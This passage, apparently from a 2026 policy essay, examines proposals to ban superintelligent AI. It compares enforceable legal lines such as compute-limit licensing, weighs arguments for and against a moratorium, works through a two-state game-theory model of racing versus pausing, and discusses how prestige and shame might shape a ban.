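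The disgrace of working without a licence comes from the danger that the licence is supposed to control, so people would be horrified by an unlicensed surgeon but not by an unlicensed street musician. A charter could also protect the companies that held one. If the department approved slightly more powerful models each year, each company could answer its critics by pointing to its approval, as NASA's managers could point to earlier flights. The bill bans superintelligence outright to try to prevent this, but that brings back the problem of defining superintelligence.

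### How the proposals compare

| Forbidden act | Can outsiders see it? | Would they agree that it happened? | Easiest way round it | Ordinary AI condemned too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a superintelligence | Not if the owner hides it | Probably not | Deny that the system qualifies | Little or much, depending on the definition |
| Announcing the aim | Yes | Usually | Use other words | None |
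| Training above a compute limit | Yes, with inspectors | Yes, once they accept a number | Train more efficiently | Some new models, but no existing ones |
| Letting AI run AI research | Only from inside the company | Probably not | Have a person approve the results | Some programming tools |
| Reaching a named ability | Only through tests | Sometimes | Control the tests | Defensive uses of the same skill |
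| Building a large data centre | Yes | Yes | Build elsewhere or use existing centres | Nearly all AI, and much else |
| Working without a licence | Yes for products, less so for training | Yes | Move abroad or stay under the size limit | Little, if licences are easy to get |

The acts that are easiest to see are mostly only loosely connected to the danger. A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed called this an inherent struggle: the more concrete the line, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people worry about. Requiring a licence above a compute limit is probably the best compromise for a law. It would give outsiders one clear violation without condemning most existing AI, as long as the government kept lowering the limit as methods improved.

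### Should anyone forbid it?

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now rather than wait for another warning shot. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* compares the danger to nuclear war. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. They accept that a ban would give up real benefits, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think superintelligence is an exception to the general rule that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies.

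Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has compared worries about superintelligence to demanding controls on jet airliners in the 1920s, before anyone had a jet engine. The comparison is partly fair, because regulators then would probably have written foolish rules for jets. But early airliner crashes killed the people on board, and engineers learned from them how to build safer aircraft. Critics of superintelligence doubt that people would survive its first failure to learn from it. A ban is also easier to accept before anyone depends on the thing forbidden, as the agreement on mirror bacteria suggests.

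Another objection is that a ban would help rivals. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said after the Statement that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so they want both countries to lead the treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one.

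The public seems to like the idea of a ban. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues think a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this, but that poll dates from 2023 and was about whether AI poses risks to humanity, which 61 per cent believed. Agreeing with a cautious sentence also commits a respondent to nothing. Neither poll shows that people think less of someone who works at an AI company, which would be better evidence of stigma.

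### When would a state want to stop?

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, but their formulas are easy to check. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both. The harm from a catastrophe is measured relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1.

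Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything, and that the stronger state usually wins. The formulas then give these results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- If it costs between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, each state does best to do whatever the other does.
- If it costs more than about 8.9 times that value, each state pauses even if the other races.

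If the loser kept 30 per cent of the benefits, the boundaries would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so anything that makes losing less frightening also makes a pause easier.

In the middle range, each state needs to know that the other has paused. A visible line would help most here, for the same reason that two governments can punish a gas attack more easily than a rising death toll. A vague promise not to build superintelligence would leave each state unsure whether the other had paused. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments might disagree, on the same evidence, about who was ahead.

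The model is also optimistic in that when both states give up speed for safety by pausing, one of them still wins safely in the end. It therefore shows that states might prefer to go slowly, but gives less support to a permanent ban. If governments really believed that a race carried a 15 per cent chance of extinction, most of them should already be above the upper boundary. They are not pausing, which suggests that they think the chance is much smaller or have not thought about it in these terms.

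### Prestige, shame and law

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and finds that reputation works in the opposite direction for AI. Governments that use poison gas lose standing, whereas leading in AI brings prestige and holding back looks like weakness. Dasdan does not measure this, but there is plenty of evidence for it. Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, won Nobel prizes in 2024 for work on AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

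Prestige can fade, as it did for eugenics, which had university chairs and the support of a former prime minister before it became a disgrace. Nuclear weapons still bring status to some of their owners, although using them is taboo. That taboo works because a state can own a bomb without ever using it. Critics of superintelligence fear that building it would itself be a catastrophe, so they can't stigmatize only its use and leave the prestige of possessing it intact.

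Dasdan argues that voluntary restraint can't last while competitors advance, which is one reason to rely on law instead of shame. Dasdan notes that more than 1,000 experts called for a six-month pause in 2023, and that the call later gathered over 30,000 signatures but produced no pause. Some company leaders also say their support for a pause depends on what others do. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office cites Hassabis as saying that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "absolutely in favor of trying" a slowdown on a similar condition.

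Such remarks are a kind of excuse, so they may be weak evidence of a norm. But shaming Hassabis or Amodei would do little to meet the condition they both name, while a law that bound all their competitors would meet part of it.

Shame can still lead a graduate to turn down a job at a company that has broken no law. Legislators also need a reason to vote for a costly ban, and British abolitionists spent twenty years giving them one before Parliament outlawed the slave trade.

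British and American government leaders have shown little sign of wanting a ban. In September 2026, other leaders called at the United Nations for pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

Within one country, a law can use almost any limit, because a single court decides whether a company has crossed it. An American judge could jail someone for breaking a legal limit of 10^25 training operations even if nobody could explain why the limit was not twice as high. No court could enforce a limit that way against the United States or China. If either broke a treaty, other governments would have to decide for themselves whether it had, and each would want to know whether the rest would act.
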